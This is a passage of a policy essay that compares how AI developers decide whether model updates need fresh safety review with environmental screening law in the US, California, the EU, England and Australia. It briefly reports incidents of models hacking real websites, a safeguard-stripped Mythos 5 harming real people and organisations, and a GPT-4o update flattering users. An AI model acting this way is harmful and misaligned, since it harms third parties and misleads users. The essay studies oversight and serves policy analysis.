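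The baseline for the compulsory regular reports includes only earlier Risk Reports, while the baseline for the 30-day rule on risky internal models includes every public analysis. The previous Risk Report dated from February, before Mythos Preview came out. A model like Model 2 could therefore be far enough beyond anything in that report to belong in the next one, but too close to Mythos Preview to trigger the 30-day rule. Outsiders would then learn of it only when the regular report was due. The August report covered the company's models as of 15 July and came out on 14 August.

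Anthropic compared the models in two ways and got conflicting results. The first was CoBench, in which the model has to find the root causes of 449 problems from Anthropic's own research that its staff had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

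If the 449 problems were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 would run from about 6 to 19 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead over Mythos Preview is harder to interpret because Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. This lowers Mythos Preview's score in particular, so an equally able model with different strengths might have beaten it on the remaining problems.

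The second measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. Lü notes that this was less than the gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. Mowshowitz equates it to about a month of progress, but suspects that the index understates Model 2's capabilities because Anthropic had no need to give an internal research model a full range of general skills.

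If he is right, a general index was the wrong measure for this decision. An internal model is risky mainly because it might speed up AI research or sabotage it, and CoBench tests abilities much closer to those risks than an average over many subjects does. Mythos 5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on the index but slightly lower on CoBench, although the CoBench difference is small enough to be chance. A developer that screened internal models by their general scores could easily classify a model that is strong at AI research as a minor update.

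Anthropic said it was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in its models. The claim that this improvement was smaller than the last therefore rests largely on the judgement of people who use the model every day, who may well be right, though outsiders can't check.

The objections were mostly about how Anthropic handled Model 2, not about the size of the jump. Anthropic reviews a model before its staff can use it, and it at first allowed Model 2 to be used only in settings with better controls. But this review was much shorter than the one before a public release, consisted mainly of discussions among senior staff, and relied mostly on tests of earlier checkpoints (versions saved during training). Mowshowitz was glad the review existed, but said that if internal use is the greater danger, as Anthropic has argued,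 the main review should come before it. An analyst quoted by Axios worried more broadly that Anthropic might pull ahead by continuing its work internally while other companies slowed down.

Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. This reply addresses release plans but not Mowshowitz's point, because a model that writes code and produces data throughout the company is in full use there, even if it began as an exploratory version.

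The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an external review of the report when Mowshowitz wrote, but in October METR published a review of the chapter on misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request. Such a review can find a bad argument, but finding out whether Model 2 is a bigger jump than Anthropic thinks would take access to the model.

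Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but it attributed this to recent cybersecurity incidents, not to Model 2. In one incident, the UK's AI Security Institute had removed Mythos 5's safeguards and given the model internet access for a test, and it carried out sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations.

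### Updates that did get a fresh review

Disputed cases make developers look worse than they are, because updates that were properly reviewed rarely draw public complaints. Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, within days of the model's system card. In April, it judged Mythos Preview significantly more capable than any of its earlier models and published a separate risk analysis, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the same day as the system card.

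Some smaller updates have also had new tests. Claude Mythos 5.1's version number suggests a minor revision, but Anthropic gave it its own system card. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted counterpart, Claude Fable 5.1, had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it had released, matching or exceeding Mythos 5 across its internal tests. Anthropic would have missed this if it had relied on the version number and skipped the tests.

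In all three cases Anthropic chose to review the update, and its rules at least arguably required it to. The cases are evidence that Anthropic reviews updates it expects to be important, but they don't show how it treats updates it expects to be unimportant, where a missed hazard is most likely.

### Why these cases can't give an error rate

Developers changed their position in two of the four disputes. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update and conceded that it should not have released it. Anthropic revised its February rating, apparently because of the missing filters. In both cases the safeguards or the model had already failed in use. The complaints about GPT-5.4 Pro and Model 2 relied only on argument, and they do not seem to have changed how either company classified its model.

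Two out of four is not an estimate of how often classifications are wrong, or even of how often disputes succeed, because these are just the cases that happened to leave a good public record. Calculating developers' error rate would mean dividing the number of dangerous updates they cleared by the total number they cleared, and neither number is public.

By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many minor adjustments. If the flattering version was one of the five, one major update in five went badly wrong. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from below 1% to above 70%, and even this understates the uncertainty, because GPT-4o is discussed here only because it failed. Any such count also leaves out Anthropic's many exploratory models.

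The number of dangerous updates is hard to estimate, because hazards that show up only when somebody looks for them will be rare in the public record, however common they are. Hundreds of millions of people could see that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them, and OpenAI knew within two days. Users could have noticed that Anthropic's filters were off only if they had asked for something the filters should have blocked. Mowshowitz also describes an Anthropic evaluation in which a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, with three incidents of hacking real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective search, which it began because of the events at OpenAI.

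The record also depends on what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic appears often in this account partly because it publishes its failures. A rival that made the same mistakes without disclosing them would have no known errors, so ranking developers by known errors would favor those that disclose less.

To measure properly how often updates cleared by developers contain serious hazards, reviewers would have to take a random sample of those updates and give each the full review it had skipped. If they examined 100 and found no serious hazard, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. To show that it was below 1 in 1,000, they would have to examine about 3,000 without finding one, which is about 600 years of updates for a single line of models that gets five major updates a year.

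## How environmental screening works

No AI developer will clear enough updates to measure its error rate that way. Environmental screening has a longer record, and objectors have repeatedly tested its rules in court. Those rules differ in who decides and how much doubt is enough to require a full assessment.

Suppose a company wants to open a quarry near a village and extend it some years later. In every country, the company supplies much of the evidence, such as how much stone it plans to remove and how many lorries it will need. Who signs the decision varies by country.

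### Federal agencies in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 applies to decisions by federal agencies. It would cover the quarry if, for example, the company needed permission from the Bureau of Land Management, the Interior Department agency that manages much of the government's land.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the Bureau first checks whether a categorical exclusion covers the quarry. A categorical exclusion is an agency's determination that a certain kind of action normally has no significant effect on the environment. An action that qualifies needs no environmental document. Without an exclusion, the Bureau must write a full environmental impact statement if a significant effect is reasonably foreseeable. If no significant effect is reasonably foreseeable, or if the significance of the effect is unknown, the Bureau writes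 an environmental assessment, a short public document that gives the basis for either a finding of no significant impact (FONSI) or a decision to prepare the full statement.

An agency that is unsure must therefore explain itself in public, which no AI developer's framework requires. But it can rely on existing data. The Bureau has to commission new research only if it is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and duration are not unreasonable. The Bureau could find the quarry's dust insignificant without new measurements, much as Google can dismiss a gain in general ability without further tests.

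The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) allow applicants and their contractors to prepare environmental documents. The quarry company might therefore draft the assessment, though the Bureau would still make the finding.

Sometimes the agency that screens a project also proposes it. The Bureau manages forests as well as quarries, and the Department of the Interior has proposed a new categorical exclusion for thinning trees on up to 5,000 acres. If it adopts the exclusion, the department will have defined the category, and its own Bureau will decide whether each project qualifies. The department does support its proposal with the Bureau's records of earlier projects and their outcomes. AI developers rarely publish that much evidence for treating a kind of update as minor.

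An exclusion does not apply in the "extraordinary circumstances" that Interior lists. In 2025 the department removed highly controversial environmental effects from the list, because people often took the phrase to mean controversy about the project itself. The list still includes highly uncertain and potentially significant effects. Interior does not require its bureaus to document their use of most department-wide exclusions, so anyone challenging such a decision might find no record of it.

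### After the common federal regulations

Until 2025, federal agencies followed common regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality, an advisory body in the president's office, first issued in 1978. The Council relied on a 1977 presidential order for its authority to bind other agencies. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the Council withdrew the regulations the following month. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final.

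The levels of review survived because Congress wrote them into the Act in 2023. Each agency now sets most of the details in its own procedures. The Department of the Interior has rescinded about 80% of its earlier regulations and moved most of them into a handbook, according to its *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* page. The handbook is guidance, so objectors will probably find it harder to enforce than a regulation.

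The Department of the Interior said it wanted to be able to change its policies more quickly. That helps when a rule turns out badly, as Anthropic found with its threshold for automated research. The drawback, as at Anthropic, is that whoever makes the decision can also rewrite the rules for making it.

Courts have also become less of a check. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, to give "substantial deference" to agencies' reasonable conclusions about environmental effects. Federal screening therefore depends more on the judgement of the agency that wants to approve or carry out the project.

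### California's fair argument test

California's own statute, the California Environmental Quality Act, covers decisions by state and local bodies. A county would typically make the decision on the quarry. It would prepare an initial study, often from reports the company had paid for, and if it found no sign of a significant effect, it could issue a negative declaration, the state's form of a negative screening decision.

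The county has much less freedom than a federal agency. It must prepare a full environmental impact report if substantial evidence supports a fair argument that the quarry may have a significant effect, even if it finds the opposing evidence more convincing. Expert opinion based on facts counts as substantial evidence, but speculation and unsupported fears do not.

Suppose the company's consultant concludes that blasting will not affect the village wells, but a hydrologist working for the villagers concludes from measurements of the rock that it might. The county can't issue a negative declaration just because it trusts the consultant more. It has to investigate the disagreement in a full report, where it can still side with the consultant.

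The test is based on the view that a brief preliminary study is poorly suited to settling disputes between experts. It also gives outsiders considerable power, since they only have to show that a serious question exists. But one credible expert can force an expensive review of a harmless project, and an opponent who only wants to delay the quarry can hire one.

### A minister who can overrule the council

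The EU's directive on environmental assessment, first adopted in 1985, has two lists of projects. Projects on the first list, such as hazardous waste landfills and large quarries, always need a full assessment. For projects on the second list, such as smaller quarries, each country decides whether an assessment is needed by examining projects case by case, setting thresholds or doing both, taking account of a project's characteristics, location and potential impact.

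England based its rules on the directive and kept them after the UK left the EU. The company would send the local council a description of a small quarry and ask for a screening opinion. If the council decided the quarry needed a full assessment, or did not answer in time, the company could ask the responsible minister, the Secretary of State, for a screening direction. The minister's direction overrides the council's opinion.

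The villagers can also ask the minister for a direction. The Court of Appeal's *Kenyon v SSCLG* (2020) quotes the 2011 regulations, under which the minister may issue one at the written request of "any person", or without any request. James Kenyon had asked the minister in September 2016 to require an assessment of 150 homes on a former brickworks quarry in Yorkshire. The council decided in November that no assessment was needed, and the minister agreed in December. Kenyon therefore got a second decision, from someone other than the council, just over three months after his request.

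An official may sign on the minister's behalf. In one negative direction from the Planning Inspectorate, a government agency that handles planning cases, an "EIA and Land Rights Advisor" signed with the minister's authority. The council then had to put the direction on its public planning register.

A second decision-maker can remove a requirement for full assessment as well as impose one. Owen (2016), in *QMark*, describes two housing projects, of 500 and 650 homes, that councils had sent for full assessment. The developers appealed to the minister, who overruled the council both times. In the larger case, national guidance suggested that significant effects were likely only above 1,000 homes. Owen's planning firm acted for both developers and presents the cases as successes, so they don't show how often ministers side with developers.

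The minister also has more freedom than a Californian county. English courts interpret "likely" significant effects as a real risk of them, and the Supreme Court has said that authorities should generally require an assessment if there is material doubt. But the doubt has to be the decision-maker's own. In an earlier case that the Court of Appeal cites, an objector argued that the views of English Heritage, a local preservation society and the council were enough to create doubt about the minister's direction that no assessment was needed. The judges disagreed, because any difference of opinion would then require a full assessment. So in England the villagers' hydrologist has to persuade the council or the minister, while in California a fair argument is enough.

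An English authority does not have to order an assessment just because the results might affect its decision. The European Commission had suggested that test as a simple check of significance, but the Court of Appeal rejected it in a case about 41 sheltered apartments on the site of a bowls club, as Reynolds explains in *Screen test*. An effect can matter to a planning decision without being significant, and the court thought the broader test would require full assessments for far more projects than the rules were meant to cover. The court's approach is a reasonable way to limit the use of an expensive procedure, but it would be a poor rule for light-touch evaluation of a model, which is cheap enough to run whenever the result might change the developer's decision.

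### Australia's first decision belongs to the proponent

Australia's federal system is the closest to current practice in AI, because a company that wants to open a quarry first judges for itself whether it needs to tell the government. If it thinks the quarry might significantly affect something that federal law protects, such as a threatened species, it refers the project to the environment minister. The minister then decides whether the quarry is a "controlled action", which needs assessment and approval. If the company doesn't refer the project, the minister may never consider the question.

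This arrangement can fail on a large scale. Environmental Justice Australia's *What's in Australia's new environment laws* argues that loopholes and blind spots in the old law let most deforestation go unassessed. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the government evidently saw a problem too. Its reform, which Parliament passed in November 2025, narrowed an exemption for continuing land uses, so landholders who want to clear vegetation more than 15 years old must now refer their plans. An inspector can check the age of trees much more easily than a farmer's opinion that the effects will be insignificant.

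The reform took effect in stages, the last on 1 December 2026, according to Beef Central's *Warning as EPBC laws come into effect today* (2026). In the same article, the Nationals' leader, Matt Canavan, warns that farmers face confusing and unfair guidelines. Confusion is a more serious problem in this system than elsewhere because landholders have to apply the rules first, and most of them are not experts in environmental law.

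The government has partly addressed this by letting the minister publish rulings on how the law applies to particular circumstances, after consulting the public on a draft. Officials must normally follow the rulings. Similar rulings would help clarify "substantially modified", an undefined term in the American state laws on AI.

The reform also created a National Environmental Protection Agency, which began work in July 2026. The agency can order audits and enforce the law, but it can approve projects only as the minister's delegate, so the final decision is still political. Penalties have also risen. According to the law firm Allens' *Federal environmental reform*, a company can now face a civil penalty of up to 10% of its annual turnover for certain breaches, subject to a cap. A system that lets proponents classify their own projects needs penalties of that size, because a company has little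 reason to refer a doubtful case if it expects a small fine and a low chance of discovery. The maximum penalty under California's AI law is small by comparison, at $1 million.

### When an approved project changes

The quarry company now wants to extend its site. An extension is the closest parallel to a model update, because an authority has already made one decision and must determine how much of it still applies.

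The EU directive originally mentioned changes to projects only if they were on the mandatory list. The European Court of Justice extended the rule to projects on the other list, reasoning that developers could otherwise avoid assessment of works with significant effects by calling them modifications. The EU then amended the directive to include any change or extension that may have significant adverse effects.

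This left open whether a size threshold applies to the extension alone or to the whole site once extended. English regulations applied the threshold to the extension "and not to the development as changed or extended". The High Court rejected that approach in *Baker v Bath and North East Somerset Council* (2009).

The case was about a composting business near Bristol whose smell had drawn many complaints. In 2006 the council gave the company permission to compost paper and cardboard as well as garden waste, to bring in more lorries, and to finish some of the composting at a second site about two kilometres away. The council did not screen the changes, because the regulations did not appear to require it. The council's own environmental health officer had said there was "no doubt" the second site would lead to complaints.

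The government's lawyer, who also represented the council, argued that the thresholds were already low, and that if they applied to the whole site, authorities would have to consider screening every modification, however small. The minister could still intervene in an exceptional case. Mr Justice Collins replied that nobody had to tell the public about the minister's power, so objectors might not know to ask for it to be used. He held that the directive requires authorities to consider how a change would affect the development as a whole.

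The threshold for waste sites was 0.5 hectares, and the original site covered 2.1. If the company had wanted to add 0.3 hectares, the extension alone would have been below the threshold, but the enlarged site would have covered 2.4 hectares, almost five times the threshold. The barristers Graham Paul and Sackman write in *The leading environmental cases of 2009* that, under *Baker*, any change to a site already over the threshold requires screening. Such a change does not automatically require a full assessment, so the authority can still clear a harmless extension quickly.

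A small change can have a large effect. Government guidance quoted in the judgment gives the example of a small runway extension that may allow larger aircraft to land, which would make the whole airport noisier. Giving an AI model a new tool can have the same kind of effect. The European Commission's one-third threshold for modified AI models applies only to the modification, as the English regulations applied only to the extension. The Commission uses the threshold to decide who is responsible for a model, and it would be a bad test of whether the model is safe.

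*Baker* also involved an unreliable baseline. Nobody had properly considered whether the original composting site needed a full assessment, and by 2009 it was too late to challenge that permission. If the council had looked only at what was new, it would have treated the existing smell as acceptable without examining it. AI developers take the same risk when they compare an update with a version that was only lightly tested.

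### When American agencies must look again

In the United States, the main case on reopening an assessment is *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989). The Army Corps of Engineers had written an environmental statement for a dam in Oregon and later supplemented it. Opponents argued that the Corps had to supplement it again because of new information. The Supreme Court held that an agency must keep considering new information after it finishes a statement. The agency must supplement the statement if it still has a major action to take and the new information shows that the action will have significant effects the agency has not already considered.

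But the Court also held that judges should accept the agency's view of whether new information is significant unless that view is arbitrary, and the Corps won. The agency therefore has to look at that information and give a reasonable explanation, but it doesn't have to convince a court that it was right.

The Act doesn't mention supplements. The Council's common regulations did, so now that they have been withdrawn, the duty to prepare supplements depends on the Court's reading of the Act and on each agency's own procedures. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026), the Council has also issued non-binding guidance that agencies need consider only the "proposed action at hand", not the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. An agency could read this as permission to judge the quarry's extension without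 considering the original quarry, the approach the High Court rejected in *Baker*.

California makes a second full review harder to obtain than the first. Once the county has completed a full report on the quarry, it can require another only if substantial changes to the project or its surroundings, or important new information, require major revisions to the report. The fair argument test no longer applies, so a court will uphold the county's decision to keep the old report if substantial evidence supports it, even if the villagers' hydrologist has substantial evidence to the contrary.

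The company has already paid for one thorough review, so it is fair to give it some certainty. That reason doesn't apply if the quarry received only a negative declaration, so California's courts then return to something close to the fair argument test. AI developers could adopt the same distinction. An update to a model that has had a full safety review could face a higher threshold for a new review than an update to one that has had only light testing.

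The law firm Lander & Rogers' *EPBC Act reform, stage one* explains that Australia's minister can reconsider a decision if there is substantial new information or a substantial change in circumstances. Since August 2026, people other than the proponent have had only 28 business days after the minister publishes a decision to request reconsideration. Important new information about a quarry may well take longer to emerge. However, a decision that a project is not a controlled action now lapses after five years unless the proponent has substantially begun work, though the minister can extend this to ten. An expiry date is useful because nobody has to notice a change or persuade an official that it is significant. Five years would be far too long for an AI model, but a developer could set an expiry date of a few months.

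The minister can also let a project continue for a limited time after deciding that it needs assessment after all. This makes correcting a mistake less disruptive, so officials may be more willing to admit one. However, the project could cause harm while it is being assessed.

### Reasons for saying no

Objectors can't effectively challenge a decision that no assessment is needed unless they know the reasons for it. English regulations from 1999 required authorities to give full written reasons for demanding an assessment, but no reasons for deciding against one. Developers were therefore entitled to an explanation of a decision that cost them money, while neighbours had no equivalent right.

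Christopher Mellor challenged a screening decision on a secure hospital at a former naval base in the Yorkshire countryside. In August 2006 the council decided that the hospital did not need a full environmental assessment. Mellor sent it more information on behalf of local residents, and in October the council reversed its decision. The developer's consultants had already asked the minister for a direction, and in December the minister overruled the council. The minister wrote that significant effects were unlikely and that Mellor's arguments had been taken into account, but did not explain why those arguments were wrong.

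In *Mellor v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that a negative screening decision need not contain reasons, but that the authority must give the reasons, or the relevant documents, to any interested party who asks. The court reasoned that people need this information to decide whether a legal challenge is worthwhile. England went further in 2011 and required a written statement of "the full reasons" with every screening decision, positive or negative.

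The reasons for a screening decision can be short. Judges accept that authorities screen projects with incomplete information, and they do not expect a miniature version of the full assessment. But when a council cleared the expansion of a grain store from 90,000 to 300,000 tonnes with one and a half sentences of explanation, the Court of Appeal found that inadequate. The council had identified traffic, noise and the effect on the landscape as the main impacts without explaining why they would be insignificant.

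A similar duty would be a small burden for AI developers. The company would publish a page explaining which tests it had compared and why it considered the differences unimportant, which would give outsiders specific claims to dispute.

| System | Who decides | Legal test | Who can ask for a second decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | The agency that approves the project or carries it out | Whether a significant effect is reasonably foreseeable | Objectors, normally by going to court, where judges defer to the agency |
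| California | The state or local body responsible for the project, often a city or county | Whether substantial evidence supports a fair argument that the project may have a significant effect | Objectors, mainly by going to court |
| EU | An authority in each member state | Whether significant effects are likely | Members of the public with a sufficient interest or an affected right, through a court or another independent body |
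| England | The local planning authority, unless the minister issues a direction | Whether there is a real risk of significant effects, in the decision-maker's own judgement | The developer, if the authority requires an assessment or misses its deadline; anyone, by writing to the minister |
| Australia | The proponent decides whether to refer the project; the minister decides whether it needs approval | Whether a significant impact on a nationally protected matter is likely | The proponent; anyone else within 28 business days of the published decision |

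## How often findings of insignificance are challenged and overturned

Published reasons help only if somebody uses them to challenge a bad decision. Researchers have counted how often objectors do this under the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and how often they win. People who cite the results often confuse three rates: the share of projects that agencies clear without a full study, the share of those clearances that somebody challenges in court, and the share of challenges that succeed. A small number of successful challenges also doesn't prove that agencies seldom make mistakes, though the same people tend to treat it as proof.

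### Agencies clear almost everything

In *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, collected the available figures. It cites a Council on Environmental Quality estimate that about 95% of reviews are categorical exclusions, less than 5% are environmental assessments and less than 1% are full environmental impact statements. Some assessments lead to a full statement rather than a clearance.

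The Council had to estimate because many agencies don't routinely count their exclusions or assessments. The Department of Energy recorded 9,060 reviews in fiscal years 2008 to 2012, and 95% were exclusions. The Forest Service recorded 14,574 in the same period, but only 78% were exclusions and 20% were assessments. Officials at both told GAO that their totals leave out some routine exclusions. Even for full statements, which agencies must file centrally, GAO found totals for 2009 ranging from 455 to 499, depending on who counted.

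The data have since improved. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) uses the largest public collection of these documents, which holds about 120,000 and covers all three kinds of review. But federal agencies may produce that many every year or two, so the collection is far from complete.

A 99% clearance rate is not alarming in itself, because the rate depends heavily on how many trivial cases are counted. The Bureau of Land Management has exclusions for snow fences and for nesting platforms for wild birds, and an agency that screens projects this minor will clear nearly everything. An AI developer that counted every rewording of a system prompt as an update could report an even higher rate.

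### Few clearances reach a court

The best-known estimate of how often objectors sue is one lawsuit for every 450 decisions. It comes from *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020), which used the Council's yearly litigation surveys from 2001 to 2013. Objectors filed 1,499 suits in that time, about 115 a year. Agencies issued an average of 513 full statements a year, including drafts. Nobody knew how many decisions the agencies had made in total, so Ruple and Race assumed that these statements were 1% of all reviews. That gave about 51,000 decisions a year and a litigation rate of 0.22%.

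The 1% figure is probably too high, because the Council's estimate was *less than* 1%. *Presidential and Judicial Politics in Environmental Litigation* (Adelman and Glicksman) estimates about 145,000 reviews a year for 2008 to 2015, of which only 0.3% were full statements. If that is right, 115 suits a year would be one for every 1,260 reviews. Objectors may therefore sue about a third as often as the better-known figure suggests, but nobody can know which figure is right until agencies count their exclusions.

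Both estimates also combine clearances with full statements, which attract far more litigation. The Council's surveys show which kind of document each court ruled on, but not which kind each suit challenged. For each kind, the table below divides the number of rulings from 2005 to 2013 by the number of documents. For exclusions and assessments, it uses both estimates of how many the agencies produced.

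| Kind of review | Documents, 2005–2013 | Rulings on adequacy | Chance of a ruling | Rulings the agency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | 440,000 to 1.2 million (estimated) | 66 | 1 in 6,600 to 1 in 19,000 | 21 (32%) |
| Environmental assessment | 23,000 to 61,000 (estimated) | 231 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 270 | 87 (38%) |
| Full statement, first final version | 1,886 | 312 | 1 in 6 | 130 (42%) |

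These chances are rough, because the estimates come from slightly different years and one lawsuit can produce several rulings, but the differences are too large for that to matter much. A full statement was at least 16 times as likely as an assessment to reach a ruling, and more than a thousand times as likely as an exclusion. In *The Procedural Hangover*, the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that argues for faster permitting, found a similar pattern in a later set of cases. Full statements made up 1% of reviews but 37% of rulings in district courts, where most cases start, and 42% of rulings on appeal.

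Judges therefore spend much of their time on projects that an agency has already studied in full, and hardly any on projects excluded from study. This may be because agencies save full statements for their largest and most disputed projects, while minor projects such as snow fences give people little reason to sue. But objectors also can't challenge an exclusion that an agency never recorded, and the figures fit both explanations. A developer's decision to skip a safety review is more like an unrecorded exclusion than a published assessment, so a low number of challenges would be very weak evidence that such decisions were right.

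The number of challenges also depends on who the opponents are. The Forest Service faced 526 of the 1,499 suits, more than twice as many as any other agency. The National Marine Fisheries Service's share of litigation over full statements was about five times its share of the statements, while the Federal Highway Administration's share of the litigation was about a third of its share of the statements. Adelman and Glicksman suspect this is partly because other laws on public land are weak, which makes NEPA the best option for people who object to logging or grazing.

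Hasty work might also attract lawsuits. Ruple and Race noticed that agencies that took longer to complete their full statements tended to face fewer challenges. But they had comparable figures for only eight agencies, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The Department of Energy was faster than average but had less litigation than expected from its share of statements.

### How often courts overturn a clearance

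Between 2005 and 2013, agencies lost 108 of 297 court rulings on the adequacy of exclusions and assessments (36%), and 42% of rulings on full statements. Ruple and Race could not test whether such differences were due to chance, and Adelman and Glicksman found no significant differences in success between kinds of claim. So once a case reached a ruling, courts seem to have upheld short reviews about as often as long ones.

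Other studies give lower figures. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* covers 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022 and reports that agencies won about 80% of the time, whether the challenge was to an assessment or a full statement. It concludes that litigation rarely changes an environmental review.

That conclusion is hard to draw from appeals alone. The legal scholar Eric Biber objected, in Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA*, that appeals are the second stage of a case and that most suits begin in district courts. Leaving out district court rulings probably makes agencies look more successful in court. According to Adelman and Glicksman, agencies rarely appeal when they lose, so many of their defeats never enter a dataset of appeals. When the Breakthrough Institute added district court cases, 26% of rulings found a legal flaw and ordered a remedy.

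The most recent figures are in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, a yearly review by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner for people who prepare these documents. Appeals courts decided 15 cases about environmental assessments in 2025. Agencies won nine outright (60%), won four in part, and lost two. They won outright in 83% of the 12 cases about full statements, but with so few cases, the difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

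| Study | Cases | Counting rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | 1,850 final outcomes, 2001–2013 | Dismissals without settlement count as agency wins; settlements are neutral | Agencies lost 19% |
| Ruple and Race | 297 rulings on exclusions and assessments, 2005–2013 | Only rulings on whether the review was adequate | Agencies lost 36% |
| Adelman and Glicksman | Samples of 498 district court cases and 334 appeals, 2001–2015 | Whether the plaintiff prevailed | Environmental groups won 35% in district courts and 27% on appeal; other plaintiffs won 16% and 14% |
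| Breakthrough Institute | 387 appeals, 2013–2022 | Whether the agency won | Agencies lost about 20% |
| Breakthrough Institute | More than 1,400 cases in district and appeals courts | Ruling found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to redo or revise its analysis | 26% of rulings |
| Danko and colleagues | 15 appeals about assessments, 2025 | Outright and partial wins counted separately | Agencies lost 13% and partly lost 27% |

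The first two rows come from the same surveys, but one figure is almost double the other, mostly because they count wins differently. In the first row, an agency wins whenever a case ends without calling its review into question, even if the objector gave up. An agency can also win because the court has no jurisdiction or the objector has no legal standing to sue. Agencies won 130 of the 151 rulings on such points between 2005 and 2013, without the court having to decide whether the review was adequate. Including these cases raises the agencies' win rate, so people can count them or leave them out to suit their argument.

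Courts overturned between one assessment in 260 and one in 700, and between one exclusion in 21,000 and one in 59,000. These estimates combine the chance that a decision led to a court ruling with the chance that the ruling went against it.

### Relying on an earlier review

Agencies also have to decide whether an old statement still covers a project or needs a supplement. Between 2005 and 2013, agencies lost 32 of 67 court rulings on supplements. This 48% loss rate was their highest for any kind of review.

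The high loss rate is easy to overstate, because 27 of the 32 losses came in the first three years. From 2008 onwards, agencies lost only five of 27 cases. Ruple and Race suggest that projects needing a supplement may be unusually difficult, or that a flawed first review attracts lasting scrutiny. Either could explain a high loss rate, but not why it fell so quickly.

The Bureau of Land Management can sign a "determination of NEPA adequacy", which records that an earlier review already covers a new action. It authorised about 18% of its actions this way between 2015 and 2018. An AI developer does much the same when it decides that the tests in an earlier system card still apply to a new version of a model.

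Ruple and Race left these determinations out of their breakdown of the Bureau's reviews because a determination contains no new analysis. That is reasonable for measuring how much work the law creates, but it leaves out some of the most relevant decisions for measuring how often an agency skips new work. Only one of the appeals that Danko and colleagues list for 2025 involved such a determination. That appeal also involved an assessment, and the agency won on some claims and lost on others.

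### What makes a finding fall

No federal agency can enforce NEPA against the others, so enforcement falls largely to people who sue. The judge in such a case decides whether the agency followed the required procedure and took a "hard look" at the likely effects, not whether the project will do significant harm.

Four appeals from the first half of 2025 illustrate what a failure looks like:

- A transport safety agency decided that a rule on liquefied natural gas did not need a full statement, without looking hard enough at how the rule would affect public safety.
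- A wildlife agency's assessment did not properly explain how the agency had dealt with scientific uncertainty. The court stressed that agencies must engage with opposing scientific views.
- The Forest Service assessed a forest restoration project without discussing its combined effects with another project that was reasonably foreseeable.
- In a different case, the Forest Service acknowledged that there were animal herds near some allotments but did not address the cumulative effects on them.

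The courts could find the fault by comparing the agency's explanation with the evidence and questions in front of it, without knowing whether anyone would be hurt or any animal would die. An outside reviewer could examine an AI developer's decision in a similar way, without rerunning tests, by looking for results that the developer knew about but did not explain. This would catch careless reasoning, but not a danger that the developer's tests had missed.

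In the cases that Adelman and Glicksman studied, objectors most often attacked the alternatives an agency had considered, its treatment of cumulative effects, its proposed measures to reduce harm, and the scope of its analysis. None of these complaints was significantly more likely to succeed than the others. Objectors directly attacked a finding of no significant impact in 13% of district court cases but 36% of appeals. Adelman and Glicksman wondered whether objectors see such findings as easier targets because the reviews behind them are less thorough, but found no sign in their data that they are.

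Even a successful challenge may not stop the project. A reversal in these statistics often means that an agency had to write a better document. Three appeals in 2025 were about what should happen after an agency had broken the law, and in all three the court left the agency's decision in force. In one, a judge explained that cancelling the decision immediately would have left the winning side worse off than if it had never sued.

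### Findings that depend on promised measures

An agency can also clear a project that would otherwise do significant harm if somebody takes measures to reduce that harm. American lawyers call this a mitigated finding of no significant impact (FONSI). The agency lists the measures in its finding and concludes that they will keep the effects below the level that requires a full environmental impact statement.

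This gives agencies and companies a strong reason to design less harmful projects. Ruple and Race think this may partly explain why the main land management agencies produced fewer full statements between 2001 and 2013. If so, part of the decline is good, because the law is meant to prevent harm.

The finding is now partly a prediction about the measures. In a hypothetical case, a quarry has a 40% chance of polluting a river, and settling ponds would prevent the pollution nine times out of ten. The remaining risk is 4%, which an authority might reasonably consider insignificant. If the company promises only to work out a clean-up plan later, the authority has no success rate to put into the calculation. To find the risk insignificant, it would have to assume that a suitable measure exists, that the company will adopt it, and that it will work, all of which a full assessment would normally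 examine.

AI developers make findings of this kind whenever they accept a dangerous ability in a model because they expect their safeguards to contain it. A developer can usually name its safeguards and test them before release, so it has less excuse than the quarry company for relying on a vague promise. It also has to keep them working, which Anthropic failed to do when its filters were off for contractors. A finding that depends on a safeguard should therefore name it, state how well it has to work, and lapse if the safeguard stops working that well.

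### When judges defer

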